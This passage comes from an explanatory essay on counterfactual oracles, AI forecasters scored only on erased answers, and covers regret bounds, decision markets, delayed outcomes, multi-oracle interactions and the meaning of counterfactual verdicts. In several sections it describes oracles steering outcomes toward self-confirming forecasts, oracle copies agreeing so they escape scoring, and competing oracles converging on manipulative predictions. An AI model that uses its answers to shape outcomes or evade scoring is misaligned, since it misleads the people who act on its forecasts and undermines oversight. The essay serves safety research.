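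With *q* at 1%, a loss of 1 appears as 100 in one round out of a hundred, on average, and as 0 in the rest. The variance of this estimate is 99, compared with 0 if the learner saw the loss every time.

Using these noisy figures in Hedge limits the expected regret to (ln K)/η + ηT/(2q), where η is the learning rate. If *m* = *qT* is the expected number of results revealed, the best η gives

regret ≤ T × √(2 ln K / m)

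For two forecasters, a million rounds and 10,000 results seen, the bound is about 11,800, or 0.012 per round. Seeing every result would reduce it to about 590.

*Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) restates the lower bound as *cT*√(ln(*K* − 1)/*m*) for some constant *c*. So in the worst case, reducing the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many hidden answers.

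Regret doesn't include the value of the hidden answers. Adding one unit for each gives a lowest guaranteed total of about 21,000 for a million questions, with about 7,000 hidden. This is close to the earlier 19,900 only by coincidence, because it grows as T^(2/3) rather than √T. For a hundred million questions, it is about 454,000, compared with 199,900 under the more optimistic assumption.

### Paying for forecasts about options nobody takes

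The same division by probability appears in decision markets, where experts earn money by forecasting the results of several options before somebody chooses one. A company choosing between solar and wind power will see the result of only one investment. Robin Hanson, who proposed these markets in 1999, suggested cancelling all bets on the option not taken.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how an expert could exploit this. Suppose the market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert to bid agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. If she says so, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she also falsely claims that wind can't make a profit, the company chooses solar. Under a standard scoring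 rule, her correction of the solar forecast then earns 2/9 of a point on average.

Chen and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is always the best policy in such a market only if every option has some chance of being taken. One way to ensure honesty is to divide the expert's score by the probability of the option the company took. The expert then scores 2/9 on average if she is honest, whichever option the company is more likely to take. With her lie about wind, she would score about −0.1 on average.

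The payments become erratic if the company nearly always follows the forecasts. If it takes the apparently better option with 99% probability, the honest expert usually earns nothing, but once in a hundred decisions she gains or loses 66.7 points for her correction about solar. The standard deviation of her payment is about 6.7, thirty times its average. If the company tossed a fair coin instead, the standard deviation would be only 0.9, but the forecasts would have no effect on its decision.

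If developers erase answers to some kinds of question more often than others, they can divide each score by the answer's probability of erasure to keep expected rewards comparable across kinds. An answer with a one-in-a-thousand chance of erasure would have its score multiplied by 1,000. A constant erasure rate needs no correction, because it reduces every answer's expected reward in the same proportion.

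Chen and colleagues also describe a way to reward a single expert for recommending an option, with no need for random choices. But the expert's reward then depends on what happens after somebody follows the advice, so this method doesn't provide a standard unaffected by the advice.

### Outcomes that arrive late

If an oracle answers 1,000 questions a day about events a year away, it gives 365,000 answers before the first true result arrives. The answers chosen for scoring must also stay hidden for that year, so each one loses more of its usefulness and people have more time to ask again.

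Delay also limits the benefit of frequent updates. QRISK3, used in Britain, estimates the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. A new version fitted to complete ten-year outcomes would rely on patients who entered the data a decade ago. Updating it every week wouldn't shorten that delay, so the harm from outdated scores would still grow in proportion to the number of patients.

### Zero rewards and skipped updates

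Armstrong and O'Rourke give the counterfactual oracle a reward of zero whenever people read its answer. This is harmless for an ideal oracle that already has the expected score of every answer. But a system that learns from its rewards could wrongly treat these zeros as information about the answers.

In the earlier example with equally likely profits of 4 and 8, an answer of 6 earns 36 on average and an answer of 5 earns 35. If erasure happens in 1% of episodes, a learner that averages in the zeros from read episodes has expected rewards of 0.36 and 0.35. It would have to try each answer about 347,000 times before the standard error of the estimated difference was as small as the 0.01 difference itself. If it skipped the read episodes, it would need about 98,000 tries of each answer, of which about 976 would be scored.

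Adding 100 to every score can stop an oracle from trying to get its answers read, but it makes the noise much worse. The learner that averages in zeros would then need about 3.7 million tries of each answer, while the learner that skips read episodes would still need 98,000.

Under negative squared loss, zero is the best possible score. An answer that people have read 50 times and that has never been erased would have a perfect average, however inaccurate it was.

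The simplest policy-gradient training avoids the problem because each update is proportional to the reward, so a reward of zero changes nothing. Many versions first subtract the average reward, which can make a zero count for or against the answer. Skipping the update, as Armstrong and O'Rourke did in their 26-company experiment, is safer and doesn't change which answer is best.

### Influence that spans many answers

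When several answers affect an outcome, hiding one may not be enough to keep the outcome free of their influence. Suppose 20 forecasts over a month all affect a company's credit. If each has an independent 10% chance of being erased before anyone reads it, the chance that all 20 are erased is 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰.

Developers would have to make one draw per month and hide all 20 forecasts or none. A 10% erasure rate would then leave a tenth of the months unaffected by the forecasts, but each group of 20 hidden answers would produce only one independent outcome. If each group counts as one score in the original formula, the best plan for a million answers hides about 2,200 groups, or 45,000 answers. The total loss rises from 19,900 to about 87,000.

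The groups must be large enough to keep an output's influence from spreading between them. Doctors who use a risk score may learn which kinds of patients it rates as high-risk and apply that knowledge to the holdout patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest having separate doctors treat the two groups, where this is ethical. A study of changes in a chatbot user's standards would have to keep some people, and perhaps their friends, away from the chatbot for months. For a national inflation forecast, the group would have to be the whole country, so there would be nothing to randomise.

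*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2013) gives a first-hand account of this problem at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Developers tested changes to its advertising system by giving the new version to randomly chosen users and keeping the rest on the old one. Splitting advertisers this way was much harder, because they competed in the same auctions and one advertiser's bid could affect what another paid. Bottou and colleagues thought that controlling for both users and advertisers at once was probably impossible.

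These experiments typically took a couple of months and required a complete working version of each change, so they were too slow to guide everyday training. Ordinary records were faster but misleading. In one sample, the second advertisement on a page got more clicks when the system predicted that the first would be popular (7.5% against 6.2%). When the researchers grouped the pages by the second advertisement's own predicted popularity, the pattern reversed in both groups. The overall difference probably arose because people who were shopping clicked on more advertisements of every kind.

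Bing's control users still saw advertisements chosen by the old system. Bing could use their clicks to judge whether the new version was an improvement, but not to learn what users would have wanted without either version. Measuring that would require a group that saw advertisements from neither.

Chislett and colleagues mention a trial in Wales that introduced a risk score for emergency admissions to different groups in stages, in random order. This design, called a stepped wedge, eventually gives everyone the score, which reduces the objection to withholding it. But once every group has the score, no group without it remains for comparison when the score is next updated.

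### Reducing the number of hidden answers

A system can't influence outcomes from before its release, and developers can train on them without hiding any answers from users. In the original example, if the world stayed the same, developers with 10,000 such outcomes would have no reason to hide further answers. The total loss would fall from 19,900 to 10,000, and the remaining 10,000 would come entirely from errors.

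Christiano keeps sampling cases after release because the world changes. Pre-training can reduce the share of later answers that must stay hidden, but not to zero.

Semi-supervised learning makes better use of the scores developers already have by combining a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. An oracle could then learn how questions are related from episodes where it never sees a score. On Arbital, Christiano conjectures that a sophisticated learner of this kind might need about as much data in total as one that uses no labels. If so, the supply of training data wouldn't be a decisive obstacle. If the method reduced the loss from errors a hundredfold, from 100/*n* to 1/*n*, the best plan would hide only 1,000 of a million answers, and the total loss would fall about tenfold, to about 2,000.

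Developers can also choose the most informative episodes. Castro and colleagues study a learner that combines several yes-or-no forecasters and asks for the true result more often when they disagree. If a share *x* of the weighted votes says yes, the learner asks with probability of roughly 4*x*(1 − *x*). It almost always asks when the votes are evenly split, but only about 4% of the time when they are split 99 to 1. Castro and colleagues prove that this learner keeps the same regret bound as one that sees every result.

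The number of results the learner needs depends on the problem. If one forecaster's expected error rate is always at least 0.2 lower than the others', the learner needs roughly √T/0.2² results over T rounds, or 25,000 in a million rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the worst case, the best strategy is to ask for results at random, and the learner needs a fixed share of all the results to match the accuracy of one that sees everything.

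This approach could weaken an oracle's protection against manipulation. If the forecasters are versions of the oracle, they could avoid scoring by agreeing with one another. Setting a minimum erasure probability for every question would mean they could still be scored when they agree, but if that minimum were one in a thousand, the correction would multiply those rare scores by 1,000. Developers could instead have a separate program choose questions without seeing the oracle's answers.

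When the score comes from a person, the question can still be answered while the system's answer stays hidden. With Christiano's coin, people can act on the overseer's own verdict in the sampled cases, so the scheme mainly takes up the overseer's time. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) analyses a learner whose queries also reveal the best action. With two options and 100,000 queries in a million rounds, its regret is at most about 140, compared with a bound of about 3,700 for a learner that only sees the losses in those rounds.

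## Whether the counterfactual verdict is well defined

Developers hide some of an oracle's answers to learn what happens without them, but "without them" can mean several things. A hospital could withhold one patient's risk score or stop using the software altogether, and its doctors would probably behave differently in the two cases. Once developers have chosen a meaning, other systems may still exert the influence they wanted to remove. And even a perfect experiment, which shows what people would have said on average, may not show what one particular person would have said.

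### Four worlds without the answer

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein) discusses four worlds developers might want an oracle to describe. The smallest change from the actual world is to hide one answer. The oracle still exists, and people have read its earlier answers and were expecting another today. Erasure actually produces this world, so developers can score the oracle on what happens there.

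Removing the oracle is a bigger change, and it may not remove the influence. When an oracle receives an important question, that is strong evidence that people want an oracle to answer it. If the oracle predicts what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist, it should therefore predict that people would build another oracle and ask that one. The second oracle would, by the same reasoning, predict a third. Hudson and Treutlein think the answers could pass back along this chain until they settled on a self-confirming prediction, which the real oracle would then output. Developers can only approximate a world without the oracle, by keeping randomly chosen groups of people away from it or by using records from before its release.

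A third possibility is that people read a simple predictor's answer in place of the oracle's. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's invented market, a company that earns 6 when nobody reads a forecast earns 4.2 + 0.6*p* after a public forecast of *p*. If the simple predictor always forecasts 8, the company earns 9, so 9 is the oracle's best answer. The oracle cannot change the company's earnings, because nobody reads the oracle's forecast. Developers could create this situation by publishing the simple predictor's forecast on randomly chosen days, and readers would lose less than if they got no forecast. But the oracle's best answer depends on which predictor is chosen. A predictor that forecasts 5 would make it 7.2, and Hudson and Treutlein warn that the arrangement would be risky if the oracle had any control over the choice. A commenter on *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* proposed a similar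 reference point, in which the oracle outputs an empty prediction.

Finally, the oracle could describe a world in which no oracle can exist. This breaks the chain of imagined oracles, but nobody knows how to train for it, since no random draw can produce such a world. Such a world would also be very different from ours. Hudson and Treutlein suggest that a world without AI systems might still produce useful research on AI safety, but it wouldn't produce good policies for delaying advanced AI. They also find it hard to say what such a world should exclude, because many existing programs make forecasts and people can inflate an asset bubble without machines.

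One reader of their post suggested imagining that oracles exist but that nobody can ever read their answers, as if by a law of nature. People would then have no reason to build a second oracle, and the world would otherwise look more like ours. Training for this scenario is still a problem, because every oracle's answers would have to be hidden at the same time.

| What the oracle supposes | Can developers produce it for training? | Distance from the actual world |
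|---|---|---|
| This answer is hidden | Yes, by erasure | Small, though people still expect an answer |
| This oracle does not exist | Only roughly, with separate groups or old records | Larger, because its past influence disappears and people look for a substitute |
| A simple predictor answers instead | Yes, by publishing that predictor's answers at random | Small, though it depends on the predictor |
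| No oracle can exist | No known method | Very large |

Hudson and Treutlein conclude that the worlds people know how to train for are less safe than some of those they don't. Also, if nobody can observe a world, no outcome can contradict the oracle, so training may favour a version of that world that is easy to predict over one that is accurate. Holtman's imagined blank screens give a definite answer, but training on them may have the same problem.

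Specifying the imaginary world doesn't settle the oracle's motives either. Hudson and Treutlein point out that an oracle could describe that world and still choose its answer for the effect on the real one. Similarly, a person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight may choose an answer to impress their friends.

Developers may not know which world a trained model is describing. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a test for models that predict text. Researchers tell the model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask what experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They ask again after telling it they will ignore its answer. If the model tends to predict simple experiments only in the first case, it may be using its influence to make the future easier to predict.

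### The reader's own world

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects to any question about a world without the answer. Once someone has read the answer, the assumption that she never learns it is false, and if the outcome depends on what she now believes, the answer describes a different world from hers. A commenter on *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* had already made much the same point, adding that the forecast could then be wrong by any amount, depending on how many people read it and how strongly it affects them.

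The objection is right about usefulness, since an investor who will trade after publication needs a different figure. But it doesn't show that the unread answer is ill defined, because the company does earn 6 on days when nobody reads a forecast.

Unlike the counterfactual question, a question about the world in which the oracle's answer is read often has several correct answers. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an oracle for her start-up's chance of success, knowing that her investors will read the answer too. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if the oracle announced them. An oracle that has to give one number is therefore choosing between her possible futures, and her question gives it no basis for the choice.

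Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities instead. Roughly, the procedure starts with the chance of success if the oracle declined to answer. It then adds every chance that would result if readers acted on some part of the set so far, and repeats this until nothing new appears. Under certain assumptions about how readers react, the result is a range from the chance without an answer to the self-confirming forecast that repeated forecasting would reach from there. If the founder's chance without an answer is 40% and repeated forecasting would lower it to 10%, she gets a range of 10% to 40%. For the company in the invented market, the same method gives a range of 6 to 10.5.

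This rule leaves the oracle nothing to choose, but it gives readers a vaguer answer. In the design of Bengio and colleagues, a separate program chooses between self-confirming forecasts, and Heitzig suggests the rule as a criterion for that choice.

### When another oracle fills the gap

Hiding an oracle's answer makes a clean test only if nothing else brings the answer's influence back. Armstrong and O'Rourke analyse what happens when people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle. Let E₁ be the erasure of the first oracle's answer and E₂ the erasure of the second's. Developers want both oracles to forecast E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of the figure *F* when both answers are hidden. But if its reward depends only on E₁, the first oracle learns to forecast E(F | E₁), and in most episodes where its answer is erased, people read the second oracle's answer.

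In the invented market, suppose each answer has a 1% chance of being erased and there is no third oracle. People ask the second oracle only if the first answer is erased, so the second oracle is scored only when both answers are erased. The company earns 6 in that case, so the second oracle forecasts 6. When the first answer is erased, there is a 99% chance that the public reads this forecast of 6 and the company earns 7.8. The first oracle's best forecast is therefore 0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6, or about 7.78.

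With three oracles in the queue, the first would forecast about 8.86. With ten, it would forecast about 10.45, almost the same as the self-confirming 10.5. None of these oracles gains anything by influencing the public. Each correctly predicts what happens when its own answer is hidden and people read another oracle's instead.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to forbid asking again. Telling the oracle to assume that every repeat will be erased too is less satisfactory, because three erasures in a row would happen once in a million attempts, and a trader who has asked three times and received nothing may well behave differently from one who lost a single forecast.

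Answers to related questions can also reveal a hidden forecast. If an oracle's forecast of a phone maker's sales is hidden but its forecast of orders for the phone's screens is public, traders can closely estimate the hidden figure. Developers could use a single erasure to hide the forecasts for the phone maker and its suppliers together, as Armstrong and O'Rourke's reward for several questions allows.

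Grouping is harder when the oracles belong to different companies. Hudson and Treutlein imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. OpenAI's oracle makes its forecast as if nobody will read it, but still accounts for the fact that people will read DeepMind's. DeepMind's oracle does the same with the roles reversed.

For example, suppose chips cost 100 if nobody reads a forecast and 70 + 0.6*p* if the public reads a forecast of *p*, and that one company's forecast is enough to produce the full reaction. If DeepMind's oracle forecasts 100, OpenAI's best forecast is 130, because that is the price when only DeepMind's forecast is public. DeepMind's best response is then 148. The two forecasts settle only when both reach 175, the same self-confirming forecast that a single oracle would reach if people read all its answers. Each oracle passes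 its own test, since hiding either forecast leaves the price at 175.

The problem is milder if each forecast adds to the reaction. If one forecast produces half the reaction and two produce all of it, both oracles forecast about 121, which is much closer to the price without forecasts but still not equal to it. If many oracles repeat one another, hiding any one forecast changes almost nothing. If there are several self-confirming forecasts, as in the newspaper's bank run, a pair of oracles could settle on either the calm forecast or the panic forecast.

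The obvious remedy is to hide both companies' forecasts together, using one shared random draw. With separate 1% draws, both forecasts are hidden in only one episode in 10,000. Each oracle therefore learns mostly from episodes in which the other's forecast is public, and their best forecasts fall only from 175 to about 173. With a shared 1% draw, both forecasts are hidden in every scored episode, and both oracles learn to forecast 100. The companies could instead keep separate draws and train only on episodes in which both forecasts were hidden, but they would get a hundredth as many scores.

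A shared draw requires the companies to agree on which questions count as the same and when an episode begins and ends. It also requires a random number that neither oracle can predict, such as one that a third party publishes after both have answered. Any other oracle on the same subject has to join the draw. Ordinary analysts needn't join if their forecasts would have been the same without the oracles, but an analyst who copies last week's published forecasts carries the oracles' influence into this week.

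Silencing every oracle also changes the world more than silencing one, especially if chip buyers normally rely on several. Developers therefore have to trade off isolation against closeness to the actual world.

### An average without a single case

Suppose none of this goes wrong. Researchers randomly assign many people either to use an AI assistant for three months or to do without it, and the two groups have no contact. They then ask everyone whether they approve of the same savings plan. Of the people who used the assistant, 80% approve, compared with 50% of the others. The assistant therefore raised approval by 30 percentage points on average.

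Maria used the assistant and approves of the plan. Would she have approved without it? The experiment has no direct answer, because she took part in only one of its two groups. It doesn't even determine what share of people like her would have approved anyway. The two populations below would produce exactly the same results, for every 100 people:

| How a person responds | Fewest minds changed | Most minds changed |
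|---|---|---|
| Approves either way | 50 | 30 |
| Approves only after using the assistant | 30 | 50 |
| Approves only without it | 0 | 20 |
| Rejects the plan either way | 20 | 0 |

In both columns, 80 of 100 people approve after using the assistant and 50 approve without it. Of the 80, 50 (62.5%) would have approved anyway in one column and 30 (37.5%) in the other. Repeating the experiment with a million people would measure the 80% and the 50% more precisely but would never show which column is right.

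Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general formula. They define the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the exposure, given that both did occur. If the outcome has probability p₁ with exposure and p₀ without it, and exposure is random, then the probability of necessity, PN, satisfies

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

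For 0.8 and 0.5, this gives limits of 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% and 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. The share of approvals that would have happened anyway is 1 − PN, which here has the same range. Tian and Pearl prove that narrowing these limits requires further assumptions.

The range can extend from 0% to 100%. In an example from *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025), an outcome has even odds whatever the experimenter does. The equivalent for overseers would be that half approve after exposure and half approve without it. Exposure might change nobody's verdict or reverse everybody's, and an experimenter who sees only the two 50% figures cannot tell these cases apart.

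Courts face the same question when someone who fell ill after exposure to a chemical sues its maker. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required the exposure to at least double the risk. If the exposure more than doubles the risk, the lower limit on PN is above one half, so the person would more likely than not have stayed well without it. The assistant raised approval by a factor of only 1.6, so the lower limit is below one half and does not settle the question.

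The figure would be exact if using the assistant never turned an approval into a rejection, an assumption Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. The row of people who approve only without the assistant would then be empty, so the left-hand column would be right and 62.5% of the approvals would have happened anyway. Monotonicity is plausible for an assistant that praises the plan to everyone, but less so if some users find the praise suspicious. Data from inside and outside the experiment can sometimes refute monotonicity, but passing that test doesn't prove it.

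Ratings with several levels, such as one to five stars, raise the same difficulty. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) gives an assumption that would determine the probabilities for such outcomes. The assumption has some testable consequences, but it "cannot be validated by data".

Other kinds of data can narrow the range. Tian and Pearl combine experiments with records of what people do when they choose for themselves. Suppose that outside the experiment half of people choose to use the assistant. Of these, 90% approve of the plan, while only 30% of those who avoid the assistant do. In the experiment, 50% of all people approved without the assistant, so 70% of those who would choose it must approve without it. For this group, using the assistant raises approval from 70% to 90%, and between 67% and 78% of those who approve after using it would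 have approved anyway.

A group's approval rate can be well defined without determining Maria's own verdict. Without the assistant, the approval rate is 50% among people in general and 70% among people who would choose to use it, and Maria may belong to both groups. Measuring her age, income and earlier opinions would give averages over smaller groups, each a better guide to her verdict if those facts are relevant.

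### What a twin network adds

To answer a question about one case, researchers have to assume something about how exposure and background combine to produce a verdict. A twin network makes that assumption explicit in a diagram with two copies of the same person or world, one with the exposure and one without. The copies share every background factor that the exposure doesn't affect, such as Maria's upbringing and her attitude to risk. Everitt and colleagues use a twin network as their two-world diagram for the counterfactual oracle.

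*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) describes the computer scientist Judea Pearl's standard procedure for counterfactuals. One first infers the background factors from what actually happened, then replaces the action, here by removing the assistant, and finally works out what the same mechanism would produce from the same background.

For example, suppose Maria's leaning towards the plan is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 100. Without the assistant, she approves if it is above 50. Using the assistant adds 30 points, so she then approves if her original leaning was above 20. This mechanism predicts the observed approval rates of 80% with the assistant and 50% without it. If she reports a leaning of 70 after using the assistant, her original leaning was 40, and she would have rejected the plan without it.

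This gives a definite verdict for one person, but only if the 30 points are the same for everybody. Suppose the assistant instead adds 10 points for half of people and 50 for the rest. Then 60% of the first half approve, as does virtually everyone in the second half, so the experiment's approval rate is still 80%. Maria's original leaning could then have been 60 or 20, and if it was 60, she would have approved anyway.

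Researchers who know only that she approved can reach any figure in Tian and Pearl's range by choosing a mechanism:

| Assumed effect of the assistant | Chance she would have approved anyway |
|---|---|
| It adds 30 points to everyone's leaning | 62.5% |
| It replaces her leaning with an unrelated one | 50% |
| It persuades everyone except the 20% who originally liked the plan most | 37.5% |

All three mechanisms fit the experiment perfectly. A twin network therefore shows only what follows from an assumed mechanism, and that assumption needs support from outside the experiment, such as a psychological theory or repeated measurements of the same person.

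A counterfactual oracle doesn't need any of this, even though its diagram shows two worlds, because it gives its forecast before the outcome is known. It never has to work out how one finished episode would have gone with a different answer. The best forecast is an average over the unread episodes that might follow, and erasure provides a sample of those. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* describes Pearl's three levels of question: what people observe, what happens after an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular past episode. Erasure is an intervention, so it answers questions at the second level. The question about Maria is at the third level, which data from the first two generally can't settle.

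### Would she, or wouldn't she?

The table of four responses assumes that Maria has a fixed verdict for each case, though we only ever see one of them. Philosophers disagree about whether there is always a fact about what the unseen verdicts would have been. In the standard accounts, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s, a sentence about what would have happened is true or false because of what happens in other possible worlds. The truth of "if Maria had not used the assistant, she would have approved" depends on what she does in the worlds most like ours in which she didn't use it.

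Stalnaker's *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968) picks out a single most similar world. Maria either approves in that world or doesn't, so either "she would have approved" or "she would not have approved" must be true, a principle called conditional excluded middle. Lewis rejected this principle in *Counterfactuals* (1973) because several worlds can be equally similar to ours. For him, "she would have approved" is true only if she approves in all the most similar worlds. If she approves in only some of them, "she would have approved" and "she would not have approved" are both false.

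The usual example, from W. V. Quine, concerns the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian? They might both have been Italian or both French, and neither change seems smaller. Lewis would count both "he would have been Italian" and "he would not have been Italian" as false. Stalnaker later replied that it is indeterminate in such cases which world the theory picks out. Neither sentence is then definitely true, but "either he would have been Italian or he would not" is true however the tie is broken.

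Maria's case could easily be like this. Without the assistant, she might have talked the plan over with a cautious sister or an adventurous colleague, depending on who happened to ring first. If nothing about the actual world favours one call over the other, Lewis would say it is false that she would have approved and also false that she would have refused. Stalnaker would say that one or the other is true, but that it is indeterminate which. On either account, a researcher who has to record a plain yes or no must choose an answer that the facts don't determine.

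The average doesn't depend on how this disagreement is resolved. In the experiment, half of the people without the assistant actually approved, and that would be true even if each of them had decided by tossing a coin. The disagreement matters more for Tian and Pearl's range, which depends on how many people have each pair of verdicts. A person whose other verdict is a matter of chance doesn't fit in any row of the table. Their model assumes that background factors determine the verdict in both cases.

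Developers can avoid the difficulty by asking for a probability. "Without the assistant, Maria had a 50% chance of approving" can be true even if neither "she would have approved" nor "she would not have approved" is. Developers can then score the probability with a proper scoring rule, using the verdicts of people who didn't use the assistant, so nobody has to invent a verdict for Maria.

### When asking changes the case

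Consulting the overseer about a question can also change the correct answer. Suppose developers define "this user has no opinion about the new tax" as "if we asked her, she would say that she has no opinion". If she has never thought about the tax, being asked may lead her to form an opinion and say she is against it. The definition would then wrongly imply that she had an opinion before she was asked.

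Robert Shope named this mistake in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (1978). It occurs when someone analyses a statement in terms of what would happen in a certain situation, but overlooks that the situation would change whether the statement is true. Daniel Bonevac, Josh Dever and David Sosa treated it as a general difficulty for such analyses in *The Conditional Fallacy* (2006).

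Christiano's coin is open to one version of the mistake, because his system acts on the verdict a person would give after careful study. If the question is whether a car should brake now, the car will have already stopped or crashed by the time a person has studied the question for an hour. "There's no point in braking" might then be correct but bad guidance for the car. Developers can fix this by recording the situation and asking what the car should have done at that moment, so that the time spent on study doesn't change the case being judged.

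The problem is harder to fix for the unexposed overseer, who by definition has not seen the system's outputs. Developers want to know what she thinks of an answer, but she can't evaluate it without seeing it, and once she has seen it she no longer fits the definition. The question "What would the unexposed overseer say about this answer?" therefore can't be answered literally, and developers need to replace it with one of three reasonable alternatives.

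Evaluators can ask the overseer for her own answer before she sees the system's, then measure how well the two agree. She actually gives an answer, so no one has to suppose what she would have said. This works well for questions with short answers, such as whether a payment looks fraudulent, but poorly for essays, because two excellent essays on the same subject may have hardly a sentence in common.

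Alternatively, someone who has never used the system can read the answer and judge it. A persuasive answer can still sway her, and she is a different person from Maria. Her verdict helps to estimate the average verdict of such readers, but it is weak evidence of what Maria would have thought.

The remaining candidate is a model of the overseer, which developers fit to verdicts the overseer gave before the exposure. The model returns a definite score for any answer. But that score is only the model's output, which may differ from the verdict the overseer would have given, and training can exploit any difference.

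### Where a definite average is enough

An average is enough when the aim is to add up results within one world. Forecasting is the clearest case, because an oracle's long-run score depends only on how its forecasts compare with outcomes when the forecasts go unread. An average is also enough to compare two versions of an assistant by how fresh readers rate their answers, or to decide whether to withdraw a product that has shifted its users' opinions. Training can also use averages, since it adjusts a system by small amounts over many episodes. The same is true of the natural-shifts reward, which is itself an average.

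Comparing the same person's verdicts in two worlds requires more than an average. Suppose a developer wants to deduct one point from the assistant's score for every approval that exists only because of exposure, and the experiment establishes with certainty that exposure causes a net increase of 30 approvals per 100 people. Exposure could have created from 30 to 50 approvals, since the assistant may also have put off up to 20 people who would otherwise have approved. The developer can penalize the net increase, but must assume a mechanism to penalize each approval created.

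Sometimes the limits alone are enough to make a practical decision. If only 30% of people would have approved without the assistant, at least 62.5% of the approvals after exposure depended on it. A bank could reasonably ask all those customers to confirm their choice, even if it didn't know which of them had changed their minds. But it could not use the same figure to tell Maria that her own approval depended on the assistant. A record of her opinion from before she used the assistant would be better evidence, though she might have changed her mind during those three months anyway.
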